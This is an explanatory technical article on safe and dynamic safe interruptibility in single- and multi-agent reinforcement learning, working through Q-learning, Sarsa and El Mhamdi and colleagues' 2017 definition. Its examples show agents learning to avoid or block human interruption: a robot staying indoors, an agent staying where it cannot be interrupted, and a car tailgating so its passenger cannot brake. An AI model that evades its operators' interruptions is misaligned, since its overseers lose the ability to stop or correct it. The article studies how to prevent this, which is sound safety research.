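# Dynamic safe interruptibility in multi-agent reinforcement learning

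## Before 2017: several learners in one environment, and the safe interruption of a single learner

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Dynamic safe interruptibility is a condition on groups of agents that learn in one environment while people occasionally override one of them. Roughly, it requires that these interventions not change what any agent learns from a given step. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapting the single-agent condition from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

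Newspapers described the 2016 work as a "big red button" that would stop dangerous AI, which El Mhamdi and colleagues call misleading because adding an off switch is not technically difficult. The difficulty is that interruptions affect what the agent learns. An interruption usually reduces the agent's reward, so a training method that steers the agent towards reward will also steer it away from situations where people interrupt it, or towards disabling the button, unless its designers prevent this.

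### How a single agent learns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for example, a robot's position and what it is carrying), chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

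The agent aims to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

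Many algorithms work by keeping a table of Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's running estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, the best known of these algorithms, revises one entry of the table after each step. Suppose the agent was in state $s$, took action $a$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. The update is then

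$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The term in brackets is the target, a new estimate equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, according to the current table. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves towards the target. For example, if the old value is 0.5, the reward is 0, the best Q-value in the new state is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, then the target is 0.9 and the new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54.

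An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out that it had underrated another one. Agents therefore commonly use an ε-greedy policy, which picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning's table converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If ε also approaches zero, slowly enough that exploration never stops, the agent's behaviour becomes optimal too.

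Sarsa is closely related to Q-learning, but the difference between them is important for interruptions. Its target is $r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, whether or not it is the best one. The name lists the data the rule needs: state, action, reward, state, action. In the example above, if the agent's next action had a Q-value of 0.2, Sarsa's target would be 0.18 and the new value 0.468. Sarsa is called on-policy because it estimates the value of the behaviour the agent is following, including its random experiments. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best behaviour from data that some other behaviour produced.

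### Several agents at once

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. All agents act simultaneously, and their combined actions in one time step are called the joint action. The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, so no agent can work out the consequences of its own action without knowing what the others did.

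Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished two ways for agents to use Q-learning in a shared environment, and El Mhamdi and colleagues later built their analysis on this distinction. An independent learner applies Q-learning as though it were alone. It records its own actions and rewards, and keeps Q-values only for those actions. A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and keeps a Q-value for each joint action, meaning each combination of the agents' actions. Claus and Boutilier studied repeated games with a single state and the same reward for all agents, though they expected many of their conclusions to carry over to games with several states.

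One of their games shows the difference between independent and joint-action learners. Agents A and B each choose action 0 or 1, and both receive 10 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. As an independent learner, A keeps two Q-values, one for each of its own actions. While B chooses at random, both values settle at 5, since each of A's actions produces a match half the time. If B starts playing action 0 nine times in ten, A's values drift to 9 and 1, even though the rules of the game haven't changed. As a joint-action learner, A keeps four Q-values, one for each pair of actions, and these go to 10, 0, 0 and 10 however B behaves.

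The joint-action learner's four Q-values rate pairs of actions, so it needs a forecast of the other agent's action to choose its own. Claus and Boutilier's learner counts how often each other agent has played each action, treats the frequencies as a forecast, and weights its joint Q-values accordingly. If B plays action 0 nine times in ten, A rates its own action 0 at 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same value as the independent learner's. This partly explains why, over 100 trials of the matching game, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat faster than independent learners, despite having much more information. However, the independent learner's Q-values mix in B's habits, whereas the joint-action learner stores its forecast of B separately from its Q-values for joint actions.

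Independent learners therefore face an environment that changes while they learn. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, the other's best reply is always paper. As soon as the first player learns to move away from rock, the best reply changes, and the second player's past experience leads it to the wrong action. The rules of the game are fixed, but for the second player the same action in the same state now yields different rewards. The proof that Q-learning converges for a single agent assumes that rewards do not shift in this way. The guarantee does not hold for several independent learners, though Claus and Boutilier observe that Q-learning can still succeed if every agent's behaviour eventually settles down.

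Designers still use independent learners, mainly because they need much smaller tables. When each of N agents has 10 actions, every state has $10^N$ joint actions, so with five agents a joint-action learner needs 100,000 entries per state, while an independent learner needs 10. Independent learners can also be used when an agent cannot observe the others' actions. They avoid the overhead of communication and synchronisation too, which *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) gives as a reason for studying them. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that some recent work uses "joint-action learner" for a single central learner that controls all the agents, while in the 1998 sense the learners observe one another but remain separate.

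### Interrupting one learner

Orseau, then at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how a human could repeatedly override a learning agent without distorting what it learns. They assume the designer has specified the reward correctly for the task, so any distortion comes from the interventions alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with which Armstrong was also affiliated, treated the question as part of the wider problem of corrigibility. A corrigible agent helps its operators correct or replace it and does not resist them. Interruptibility is an attempt to make one part of that idea precise.

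Their example is a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1, because carrying is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside, leaving it with a reward of 0. Based on its data, the robot estimates that going outside is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so it learns to stay in. The human meant only to protect the robot from the rain, but the training treated the interruptions as part of the task.

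The arithmetic holds if reward is counted per trip. Orseau and Armstrong's diagram of the task also shows going outside as a separate step with a reward of 0. Counted per time step, carrying would average 0.5 even in dry weather, and sorting would be the better job from the start. A larger reward for carrying would fix this without changing the lesson.

In 2015, Armstrong proposed giving the agent a compensatory reward that cancels the effect of a single interruption. The 2016 paper instead addresses how interruptions appear in the agent's data. The robot's problem arose because the shutdown appeared in its data as something the environment does. Orseau and Armstrong therefore redefine an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, during which it follows a policy imposed by its operators. The recorded data then look as if the agent had chosen those actions.

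An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function $I$ gives a number between 0 and 1 that expresses whether the current situation calls for an interruption, for instance because the robot is on the verge of a cliff or an authorised operator has sent a signal. The interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the imposed behaviour, such as braking or stepping back. The third part is the interruption probability $\theta_t$, which may vary with time. An operator, in the mathematical sense, combines these with the base policy $\pi$, the way the agent chooses actions when nobody interrupts it:

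$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t\, I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t\, I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The agent follows the interruption policy with probability $\theta_t I(s)$ and its base policy otherwise. Suppose a car's base policy brakes with probability 0.2 in some state, its interruption policy always brakes, and $\theta_t$ is 0.9. If a passenger has pressed the stop button, so that $I(s) = 1$, the car brakes with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. El Mhamdi and colleagues simplify the scheme by restricting $I$ to two values, 0 when the button is released and 1 when it is pushed.

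$\theta$ is the chance that the agent obeys once a human has pressed the button, not the chance that the human presses it. Orseau and Armstrong note that it belongs to the agent and not to the environment. At $\theta = 0.9$ the agent ignores one press in ten on average. They accept this disobedience so that the agent can explore, since an agent that always obeyed in some state might never try certain actions there and so never learn their value. They also require $\theta$ to rise towards 1, so that in the long run the agent obeys practically every time, and they give schedules under which it rises slowly enough for exploration to continue. The drawback is that the agent is least obedient early in training, when it is also least competent.

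### What counts as safe, and which algorithms qualify

Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility by what the agent would do if the interruptions stopped. If they stop at time $t$ and the agent continues with its base policy, there may be a gap between the discounted reward it can then expect and what the best possible policy would earn from the same time. The base policy is safely interruptible if this gap shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, given some suitable sequence of $\theta$ that rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the gap's average over time go to zero. The designer can choose $\theta$ but can't control when the operator interrupts or what the operator imposes, so the definition covers careless and even hostile operators.

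El Mhamdi and colleagues paraphrase this as saying that the learned policy has the same expected value whether or not interruptions took place in training. That is close, but the original definition compares two policies from the same point in the same history. An agent that an interruption had left in a bad position, with no way to recover, could therefore still meet the definition if it acted as well as possible from there.

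An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives, including during interruptions, is not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a also gives 1, but the operator can force b, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a has a value of 2, and always choosing b in the first state has a value of 1.8. Once $\theta$ reaches 0.5, always choosing a has a value of at most 1.75. The agent therefore stays permanently in the first state, where it cannot be interrupted. If the interruptions stopped, the value of its policy would still be 0.2 below the optimum at every step.

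Q-learning meets the definition, but Sarsa does not. Q-learning's target uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there, so interruptions change which entries of the table the agent updates and how often, but not the value towards which each entry moves. Sarsa's target uses the next action actually taken, which during an interruption comes from the interruption policy, so interruptions affect the Q-values it learns. In the warehouse example, suppose the shutdown is recast as a forced action, "go back in empty-handed", that gives a reward of 0. Leaving discounting aside, Q-learning values a trip outside at 1 whatever $\theta$ is, because carrying a box is the best action there. Sarsa averages over the actions taken, so with rain on half the trips it values a trip at $1 - \theta/2$. This drops below the 0.6 for sorting once $\theta$ passes 0.8, and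 since $\theta$ has to approach 1, the robot ends up indoors. A small change makes Sarsa meet the definition. Orseau and Armstrong's "Safe Sarsa" draws the next action in the target from the base policy, even when the agent has just carried out a forced one.

Safety in this sense reduces reward. As long as it keeps raining and the human keeps intervening, the Q-learning robot earns an average of 0.5 a trip, while a robot that had learned to stay indoors would earn 0.6. This loss is intentional, because the designers wanted the robot to carry boxes in and wanted to be able to stop it in the rain.

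Both positive results require an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and exploration that continues despite the interruptions. The guarantee holds only in the limit and doesn't bound how far the agent's choices may stray during training. Orseau and Armstrong extend the weaker version of the result to an idealised, uncomputable agent that learns to act well in any computable deterministic environment. They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without Q-values, can be made safe as easily. They also set aside scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at two every morning, because operators would want the agent to anticipate and prepare for them. In a footnote, they warn that deleting the interrupted stretches from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

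The result for Q-learning depends mainly on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the learner's action. Under this assumption, interruptions can change which actions the learner takes without changing the consequences of any given action. This does not hold for an independent learner in a Markov game, because the consequences of its actions also depend on what the other agents do, and an operator may be interrupting them too.

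## How interrupting one learner changes what another learns

### Two cars on a narrow road

El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of two self-driving cars that keep learning as they drive. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind, and the road is too narrow for Bob's car to overtake. Each car is rewarded for reaching its destination quickly and penalised for getting too close to the vehicle in front. Another version of the paper, *Can AIs Learn to Avoid Human Interruption?* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), adds a penalty for breaking the speed limit. Without human intervention, the cars learn to drive as fast as they can while staying far apart.

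Now suppose the passengers can take over. Bob never does, but Adam often brakes for safety, except when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. In the notation of interruption schemes, the initiation function for Bob's car is always 0, and Adam's is 1 when his car is going fast and Bob's is not too close, and 0 otherwise. Whenever Adam brakes, Bob's car has to slow down too and loses reward. If Bob's car follows closely, it gets a small penalty, but Adam doesn't brake.

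El Mhamdi and colleagues give no numbers for this comparison, so the ones here are invented. Suppose Bob's car earns a reward of 1 per time step at full speed and 0.4 when Adam's braking slows it down, and that driving too close lowers the reward by 0.2. Without interruptions, keeping a safe distance earns 1 per step and tailgating earns 0.8, so the car learns to keep its distance. If Adam brakes in half of the steps in which Bob's car is at a safe distance, keeping that distance earns only 0.7 on average. Tailgating still earns 0.8, so the car learns to tailgate. With these numbers, the car switches to tailgating once Adam brakes in more than a third of the steps at a safe distance.

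Then it snows, and Adam wants to slow down because his car is going too fast and may crash at any turn. His controls still work, but he can't brake safely because Bob's car, which nobody ever interrupted, has learned to drive right behind him.

El Mhamdi and colleagues write that the cars have found a way to manipulate Adam into never braking, which suggests more than the example requires. Bob's car only needs to have learned from its past rewards that following closely earns more than keeping its distance. It doesn't need a model of Adam or a concept of an interruption.

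A larger penalty would solve the problem in this case. If the penalty for driving too close were 0.7, tailgating would earn 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 the car would get at a safe distance even if Adam braked all the time. But the designers would have to know beforehand how much the passengers' interventions will reduce the cars' rewards. El Mhamdi and colleagues say interruptions are meant to let people react to situations that the designers did not include in the model, so it seems unwise to rely on the designers to anticipate them.

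The example also depends on Adam's habit of not braking when Bob's car is close. If he braked half the time whatever the distance, tailgating would earn 0.5 and keeping a safe distance 0.7, so Bob's car would have no reason to come closer. Hendrikx gives a looser version without this habit in *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university where three of the four authors worked. The driver in front brakes often, and the second car eventually gets confused about when to brake, so it may stay too close or drive too slowly. That seems possible, but it doesn't explain why the car would learn to tailgate in particular.

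In a variant, Adam is malicious and wants Bob's car to learn something dangerous. With the numbers above, he could achieve this by braking in more than a third of the steps in which Bob's car keeps its distance, and never when it comes close. El Mhamdi and colleagues call such an operator Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily badly. They argue that the cautious and the malicious Adam require the same solution, because the interruptions and their consequences are analogous. This is convincing for Bob's car, because Adam's motive doesn't appear in the data it learns from. It would learn the same thing from either Adam if they braked at the same moments.

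*Deep Safety* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's report on the conference where El Mhamdi and colleagues presented their work, describes the problem in terms of incentives. Each agent may be indifferent to its own interruption, but if interrupting A affects B, then B has an incentive to prevent it. This fits the example of the cars well but is too narrow in general, because interrupting one agent can also distort what another learns when neither can prevent the interruption.

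### A game with two agents and two actions

El Mhamdi and colleagues use their second example, which is simple enough to calculate, to prove that independent learners can fail their 2017 condition. It is Claus and Boutilier's matching game, with agents a and b and the reward for matching reduced from 10 to 1. El Mhamdi and colleagues say they based it on Claus and Boutilier's "penalty game", but that is a different game, with three actions per agent and a penalty for certain mismatches.

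Both agents are independent Q-learners. The game has only one state and the discount factor is 0, so Q-learning's target is the reward from the current step. Agent a's Q-value for action 0 therefore settles at the probability that b plays 0, and its Q-value for action 1 at the probability that b plays 1. The same holds for b, with the roles reversed.

El Mhamdi and colleagues examine a single update in this game and don't calculate where the Q-values end up. The long-run figures below come from a new calculation with the exploration rate ε fixed at 0.1 and the interruption probability θ fixed at 0.9. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 plays its preferred action with probability 0.95, because half of its random choices also fall on that action.

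Without interruptions, independent learners do well in this game. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, which used a different exploration rule, both agents settled on action 0 in about half of the trials and on action 1 in the other half. When a pair has settled on 0, each agent's Q-value is 0.95 for action 0 and 0.05 for action 1.

Suppose an operator now begins to interrupt b at every step, with an interruption policy that always plays 1, and leaves a alone. Agent b obeys with probability 0.9. Otherwise it follows its base policy, which still prefers 0. It therefore plays 0 with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and 1 with probability 0.905. More generally, if $\pi_b(0)$ is the probability that b's base policy plays 0, agent a's Q-values move towards

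$$Q_a(0) = (1-\theta)\,\pi_b(0), \qquad Q_a(1) = 1 - (1-\theta)\,\pi_b(0).$$

Agent a's estimate for action 0 falls from 0.95 to 0.095, and its estimate for action 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.905. The agent switches to action 1, although nobody interrupted it.

Because a now usually plays 1, b's estimate for action 0 falls from 0.95 to 0.05, and its estimate for action 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.95. Agent b's base policy comes to prefer the action the operator was forcing on it. Agent a's estimates move a little further, to 0.005 and 0.995. If the operator stops interrupting at this point, both agents continue to play 1.

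In this game the change does no harm, because matching on 1 gives the same reward as matching on 0. Claus and Boutilier also consider a version in which the two rewards differ. If matching on 0 gave a reward of 2 and matching on 1 gave 1, the same interruptions would still move the pair from 0 to 1. The agents would stay there after the interruptions stopped, with about half their former reward, because neither could gain by going back to 0 alone.

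The size of the effect depends on θ. Any θ above 0 shifts a's Q-values, but a only changes its preferred action once b plays 1 more than half the time. If b's base policy prefers 0, that happens when θ exceeds about 0.47. At θ = 0.3, a's estimate for action 0 would drop from 0.95 to 0.665, and a would still prefer 0. But θ has to rise towards 1, so it will eventually pass the threshold if interruptions continue at every step for long enough.

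### When the operator interrupts both agents

In El Mhamdi and colleagues' own set-up, both agents are interrupted. At every step, the operator calls for a to play 0 and b to play 1, and each agent obeys with probability θ, independently of the other. With θ at 0.9, b plays 1 at least 90.5% of the time, whatever its base policy, so a learns to prefer 1. Likewise, a plays 0 at least 90.5% of the time, so b learns to prefer 0. Each agent's base policy therefore comes to match the action the operator forces on the other agent, which is the opposite of the action the operator forces on it.

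This adaptation is sensible while the interruptions continue, because the agents match 17.2% of the time, compared with 9.9% if their base policies had both stayed at 0. When the interruptions stop, both agents follow their base policies, so a plays mostly 1 and b plays mostly 0. They then match only when exactly one of them explores its less preferred action, which happens 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. A coordinated pair with the same exploration rate matches 90.5% of the time.

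| Interruptions | a's Q-values for 0 and 1 | b's Q-values for 0 and 1 | Matches during interruptions | Matches once they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pair settled on 0) | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | n/a | 90.5% |
| Operator forces b to 1 | 0.005, 0.995 | 0.05, 0.95 | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Operator forces a to 0 and b to 1 | 0.095, 0.905 | 0.905, 0.095 | 17.2% | 9.5% |

Holding ε and θ constant understates the problem. If θ rises towards 1 and ε falls towards 0, the Q-values in the last row approach 0 and 1, and the pair will almost never match once the interruptions stop.

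The 9.5% figure describes the agents' behaviour when the interruptions end, and they could recover if they kept learning. Agent a would find that action 0 now earns a reward, because b plays it, and b would find the same about action 1. Once either agent switched, the pair would usually coordinate. How long this takes depends on the learning rate. With learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each Q-value is the average of all the rewards its action has earned. After 1,000 steps of these interruptions, the pair would then need about 900 uninterrupted steps before either agent's preference changed. Claus and Boutilier describe a similar difficulty in games without interruptions. The longer agents spend in a poor arrangement, the lower their learning rate becomes, and the more experience they need to overcome the early bias.

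Agents are less likely to recover if they do most of their learning before people use them. In EPFL's article, El Mhamdi suggests training a shuttle-bus system in simulation and then installing the pre-trained algorithm in a self-driving car with a low exploration rate. If someone had interrupted the simulated buses during training, the installed policy could include any resulting bias, and the car would have few chances to correct it because it would rarely explore.

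### Why a safe algorithm for each agent does not help

All of this happens with Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong proved to be safely interruptible for a single learner. Their result still holds here when only one agent is learning. Suppose b stopped learning and played 0 with probability 0.95 forever, and the operator interrupted only a, forcing it to play 1. Agent a would play 0 in only 9.5% of steps, so it would learn about that action more slowly. But its estimates would still settle at 0.95 for action 0 and 0.05 for action 1, whatever the value of θ. It would return to playing mostly 0 when the interruptions ended.

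How an interruption affects a learner depends on where it appears in the learner's data. Orseau and Armstrong protected a single learner by treating an interruption as a change in its own behaviour. (EPFL's article mistakenly describes their remedy as weighting the robot's reward by the chance of rain.) When the operator forces a to play 1, a records the action 1 and the reward that followed, so the reward counts towards the right Q-value. When the operator forces b to play 1, a records only its own action and a reward, and b's action appears only through its effect on that reward. Because b is part of a's environment, b's θ affects that environment.

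Q-learning is safe for one learner because its target uses the best next action. That doesn't help here, because in the matching game the reward the learner has just received already depends on whether the operator interrupted the other agent. With a discount factor of 0, the next state drops out of the target, so Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa all have the same target and would learn the values in the table.

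El Mhamdi and colleagues state that the cars would not be safely interruptible if each separately used a safe algorithm designed for one agent. They don't derive this for the cars, but it follows from the fact that nobody ever interrupts Bob's car. Any algorithm that learns well without interruptions would satisfy the single-agent condition there, and Bob's car would still learn to tailgate. A safe algorithm in Adam's car could keep that car from learning to avoid Adam's braking, but it would have no influence on the car behind.

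A second difficulty in the matching game is that an agent's own interruptions can affect it indirectly. When the operator interrupted only b, agent a responded to the forced actions, and b's Q-learning responded to a rather than to the forced actions themselves. As a result, b came to prefer the forced action, even though its algorithm is safe to interrupt when an agent learns alone.

Agents in a shared environment have to adapt to one another, so one could object that a and Bob's car are learning as they should. If b really did prefer action 1, a would be right to switch. El Mhamdi and colleagues answer that agents should learn the dynamics of the environment without learning the pattern of interruptions. However, an independent learner cannot separate the two. Suppose one partner's own policy plays 1 with probability 0.905, while another partner's policy prefers 0 but its operator overrides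 it nine times in ten. Agent a's actions and rewards would have the same distribution with either partner, so no learning rule that uses only this data could lead a to adapt to the first partner and ignore the interruptions of the second.

El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that safe interruptibility may not be achievable when agents don't communicate at all, and that the cars in the example would need some shared norms of communication. Bob's car would at least need information on whether the car in front slowed down because of its own policy or because Adam pressed the brake.

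## The 2017 definition of dynamic safe interruptibility

### Why optimality no longer worked as a standard

The 2016 condition compares a learner's base policy with the best possible policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues do not extend this comparison to several learners because each agent's best policy depends on the policies of all the others, and because most multi-agent learning algorithms are not guaranteed to reach optimal behaviour, or even a stable arrangement.

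In the matching game, for example, a's best policy is to play whatever b plays. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. It is the usual counterpart of an optimal policy in games, but a game may have several equilibria with different rewards. This happens in the version of the matching game where matching on 0 pays twice as much as matching on 1.

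Orseau and Armstrong state their definition for any computable environment, so the older condition can be applied with the other agents treated as part of each agent's environment. The best policy would then be the best response to everything the other agents do, including what their operators make them do. On the narrow road, tailgating is the best policy for Bob's car because of Adam's braking habit, so tailgating would satisfy the condition even though El Mhamdi and colleagues wanted to prevent it.

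The second reason is that the agents might not reach an equilibrium, even if any equilibrium were good enough. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite two analyses, from 2009 and 2010, of Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration in simple games. They later mention that many update rules converge for joint-action learners, so this reason applies mainly to independent learners. Researchers have learned more about independent learners since 2017.

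### Convergence results for independent learners since 2017

The new results cover particular classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Before 2017, the main guarantee for Markov games of this kind was for minimax Q-learning, in which each player chooses the policy with the best worst case. According to *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026), minimax Q-learning requires players to observe actions, know the game's structure, and solve a small game at every step. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) removes the first two requirements, so players do not see each other's actions and do not need to know that the game is zero-sum. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) reports that convergence proofs for two-player zero-sum games exist for both independent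 Q-learning and independent policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise the agent's own reward instead of choosing actions from a table of Q-values.

Potential games are the other main class. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function shared by all agents changes by the same amount as that agent's expected reward. Games in which all agents receive the same reward, such as the matching game, are the simplest case. According to *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, independent policy-gradient methods converge at a polynomial rate in Markov potential games. More recent work allows the potential property to fail by up to a fixed error α, and a 2026 method has a high-probability bound on how far the agents fall short of equilibrium play while they learn. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026)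 claims that one algorithm converges in both two-player zero-sum games and same-reward games with any number of agents, without needing access to the other agents' actions.

Outside these classes, the guarantees are narrower. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* cites a 2026 result by Höfer and Soner for games with continuous actions, where the agents' interests need not be opposed or shared and each agent sees only the state and its own rewards. The result assumes strong monotonicity, which roughly means that the agents' separate efforts to improve lead them towards a single equilibrium.

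For independent learners, the convergence theorems for these classes don't show that the older condition could be restored with equilibrium in place of optimality. That version would require the agents to approach base policies that would form an equilibrium if all interruptions stopped. The theorems describe agents that act according to their own learning rules, and an interrupted agent does not.

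The matching game is a same-reward game, a class of games with convergence proofs. But if the operator keeps forcing a to play 0 and b to play 1, with θ rising to 1, each agent's data become practically the same as if its partner had settled on the forced action by itself. Independent learners that adapt properly to such partners will end up with the mismatched base policies described earlier, whatever algorithm they use. However long they have trained, they lose the reward of at least the first step after the interruptions stop, so the gap does not shrink to zero.

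Zero-sum games have the same problem. Suppose agent a wins a point from agent b when their actions match and loses a point when they differ. In equilibrium, both play at random and a breaks even on average. If an operator always forces b to play 1, a learns to play 1 because it looks like the better action in a's data. Agent b sees a playing 1, so b's base policy comes to prefer 0. When the interruptions stop, a loses almost every round until it adapts.

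In a zero-sum game, a player's best worst-case policy doesn't depend on the opponent's habits, so it gives the older condition a fixed standard. Minimax Q-learning, in which agents observe each other's actions, computes this policy from Q-values for joint actions. Interruptions change how often the agents play a joint action but not what it leads to, so the older condition could probably be restored for these learners, provided that they keep trying every joint action. Restoring it for independent learners would require at least a signal that someone had been interrupted, and a new proof that the convergence theorems still hold when agents use that signal.

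### The two conditions

El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions leave the learning process unchanged, which is why they call the property "dynamic". The definition applies to a whole system, which consists of a Markov game with $m$ agents, the agents' Q-value tables, their learning rule, and possibly a processing function that filters the data before the agents learn from them. The agents act according to their interruptible policies, $\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi^{\varepsilon})$, where $\pi^{\varepsilon}$ is an ε-greedy base policy. The system satisfies dynamic safe interruptibility if two conditions hold for every initiation function $I$ and every interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$.

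The first condition concerns exploration. There must be a sequence $\theta$ such that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\theta_t = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl|\{\,t : (s_t,a_t)=(s,a)\,\}\bigr| = \infty \ \text{ for each pair } (s,a)\in S\times A.$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of joint actions, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and joint action at step $t$. The vertical bars give the number of steps in the set, so the second part requires every pair of a state and a joint action to occur infinitely often. El Mhamdi and colleagues call this condition infinite exploration, and they call a sequence $\theta$ that meets it admissible. As in the single-agent case, $\theta$ must not rise too quickly.

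The second condition concerns individual updates. For every agent $i$, every step $t$, every state $s_t$, every action $a_t$ and every possible table $Q$,

$$P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}=Q \,\big|\, Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,\,s_t,\,a_t,\,\theta\bigr) = P\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}=Q \,\big|\, Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,\,s_t,\,a_t\bigr).$$

$Q^{(i)}_t$ is agent $i$'s table of Q-values at step $t$. The left side is the probability that agent $i$ holds the table $Q$ after the update, given the tables of all the agents, the state, the action and the interruption probabilities θ. The right side is the same probability without conditioning on θ. The equation means that knowing θ does not help to predict the next table if one already knows the tables, the state and the action.

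The equation includes every agent's table, not only agent $i$'s, because an ε-greedy agent's base policy follows from its table and its exploration rate. Fixing the tables therefore determines how every agent would act without interruptions. If agent $i$'s next table still depends on θ, the interruptions must be the cause.

In the second condition, $a_t$ is the joint action for a joint-action learner and only the agent's own action for an independent learner. The condition is harder for independent learners to meet because the other agents' actions can still vary with θ.

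In the matching game with a reward of 1 and ε = 0.1, suppose that a's Q-value for action 0 is 0.5 and its learning rate is 0.1, that b's table has its highest value for 0, and that an operator calls for b to play 1. Agent a now plays 0. Its Q-value rises to 0.55 if b also plays 0 and falls to 0.45 otherwise. Agent b plays 0 with probability 0.95 × (1 − θ), which is 0.95 if θ is 0 and 0.095 if θ is 0.9. The probability that a's Q-value rises therefore depends on θ, so the system fails the second condition. A joint-action learner would instead update its entry for the pair in which both play 0. This pair always gives a reward of 1, so an entry of 0.5 would rise to 0.55 whatever θ was.

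The designer fixes the sequence θ, so it isn't a random quantity, and conditioning on it only makes sense as shorthand. The natural reading is that the probability on the left must be the same for every admissible θ. At each single step, this condition compares interrupted agents with uninterrupted ones, which is the comparison that matters most. A sequence that is always 0 isn't admissible, because it doesn't rise to 1, but an admissible sequence can be 0 up to any given step and rise afterwards.

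The definition fixes the state, the action and the Q-tables before comparing updates, so it allows interruptions to change how Q-values develop over training. For example, if an operator keeps b from playing 0, the entry for both agents playing 0 is rarely updated, and after 100 steps it will probably be further from its final value than it would have been without interruptions. In the published reviews of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper, one reviewer summarises the condition as requiring that interruptions leave the probability of any given Q-value during training unchanged, which is much stronger than the actual definition.

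### Neutral learning rules

To check the second condition directly, one would have to work out the distribution of the next table for every possible situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore introduce the neutral learning rule, a property of the update that is easier to verify. Let $F$ be the function that turns an agent's current table and one experience into its next table. A neutral rule meets two requirements:

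1. $F$ does not depend on θ.
2. Each experience is independent of θ once the state, the joint action and the Q-values are given.

Q-learning is neutral. Its update uses the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and the rules of the game determine the reward and the next state from the state and the joint action. An interruption can change the joint action, but neutrality treats that action as given. The update also uses the highest Q-value in the next state, which the agent reads from its own table.

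Sarsa is not neutral, because each experience also contains the agent's next action, which depends on θ if the operator calls for an interruption in the next state. In the earlier numerical comparison of the two rules, if the operator tries to force the lower-valued action next, and ignoring exploration, Sarsa's new value is 0.468 with probability θ and 0.54 otherwise, while Q-learning's is always 0.54.

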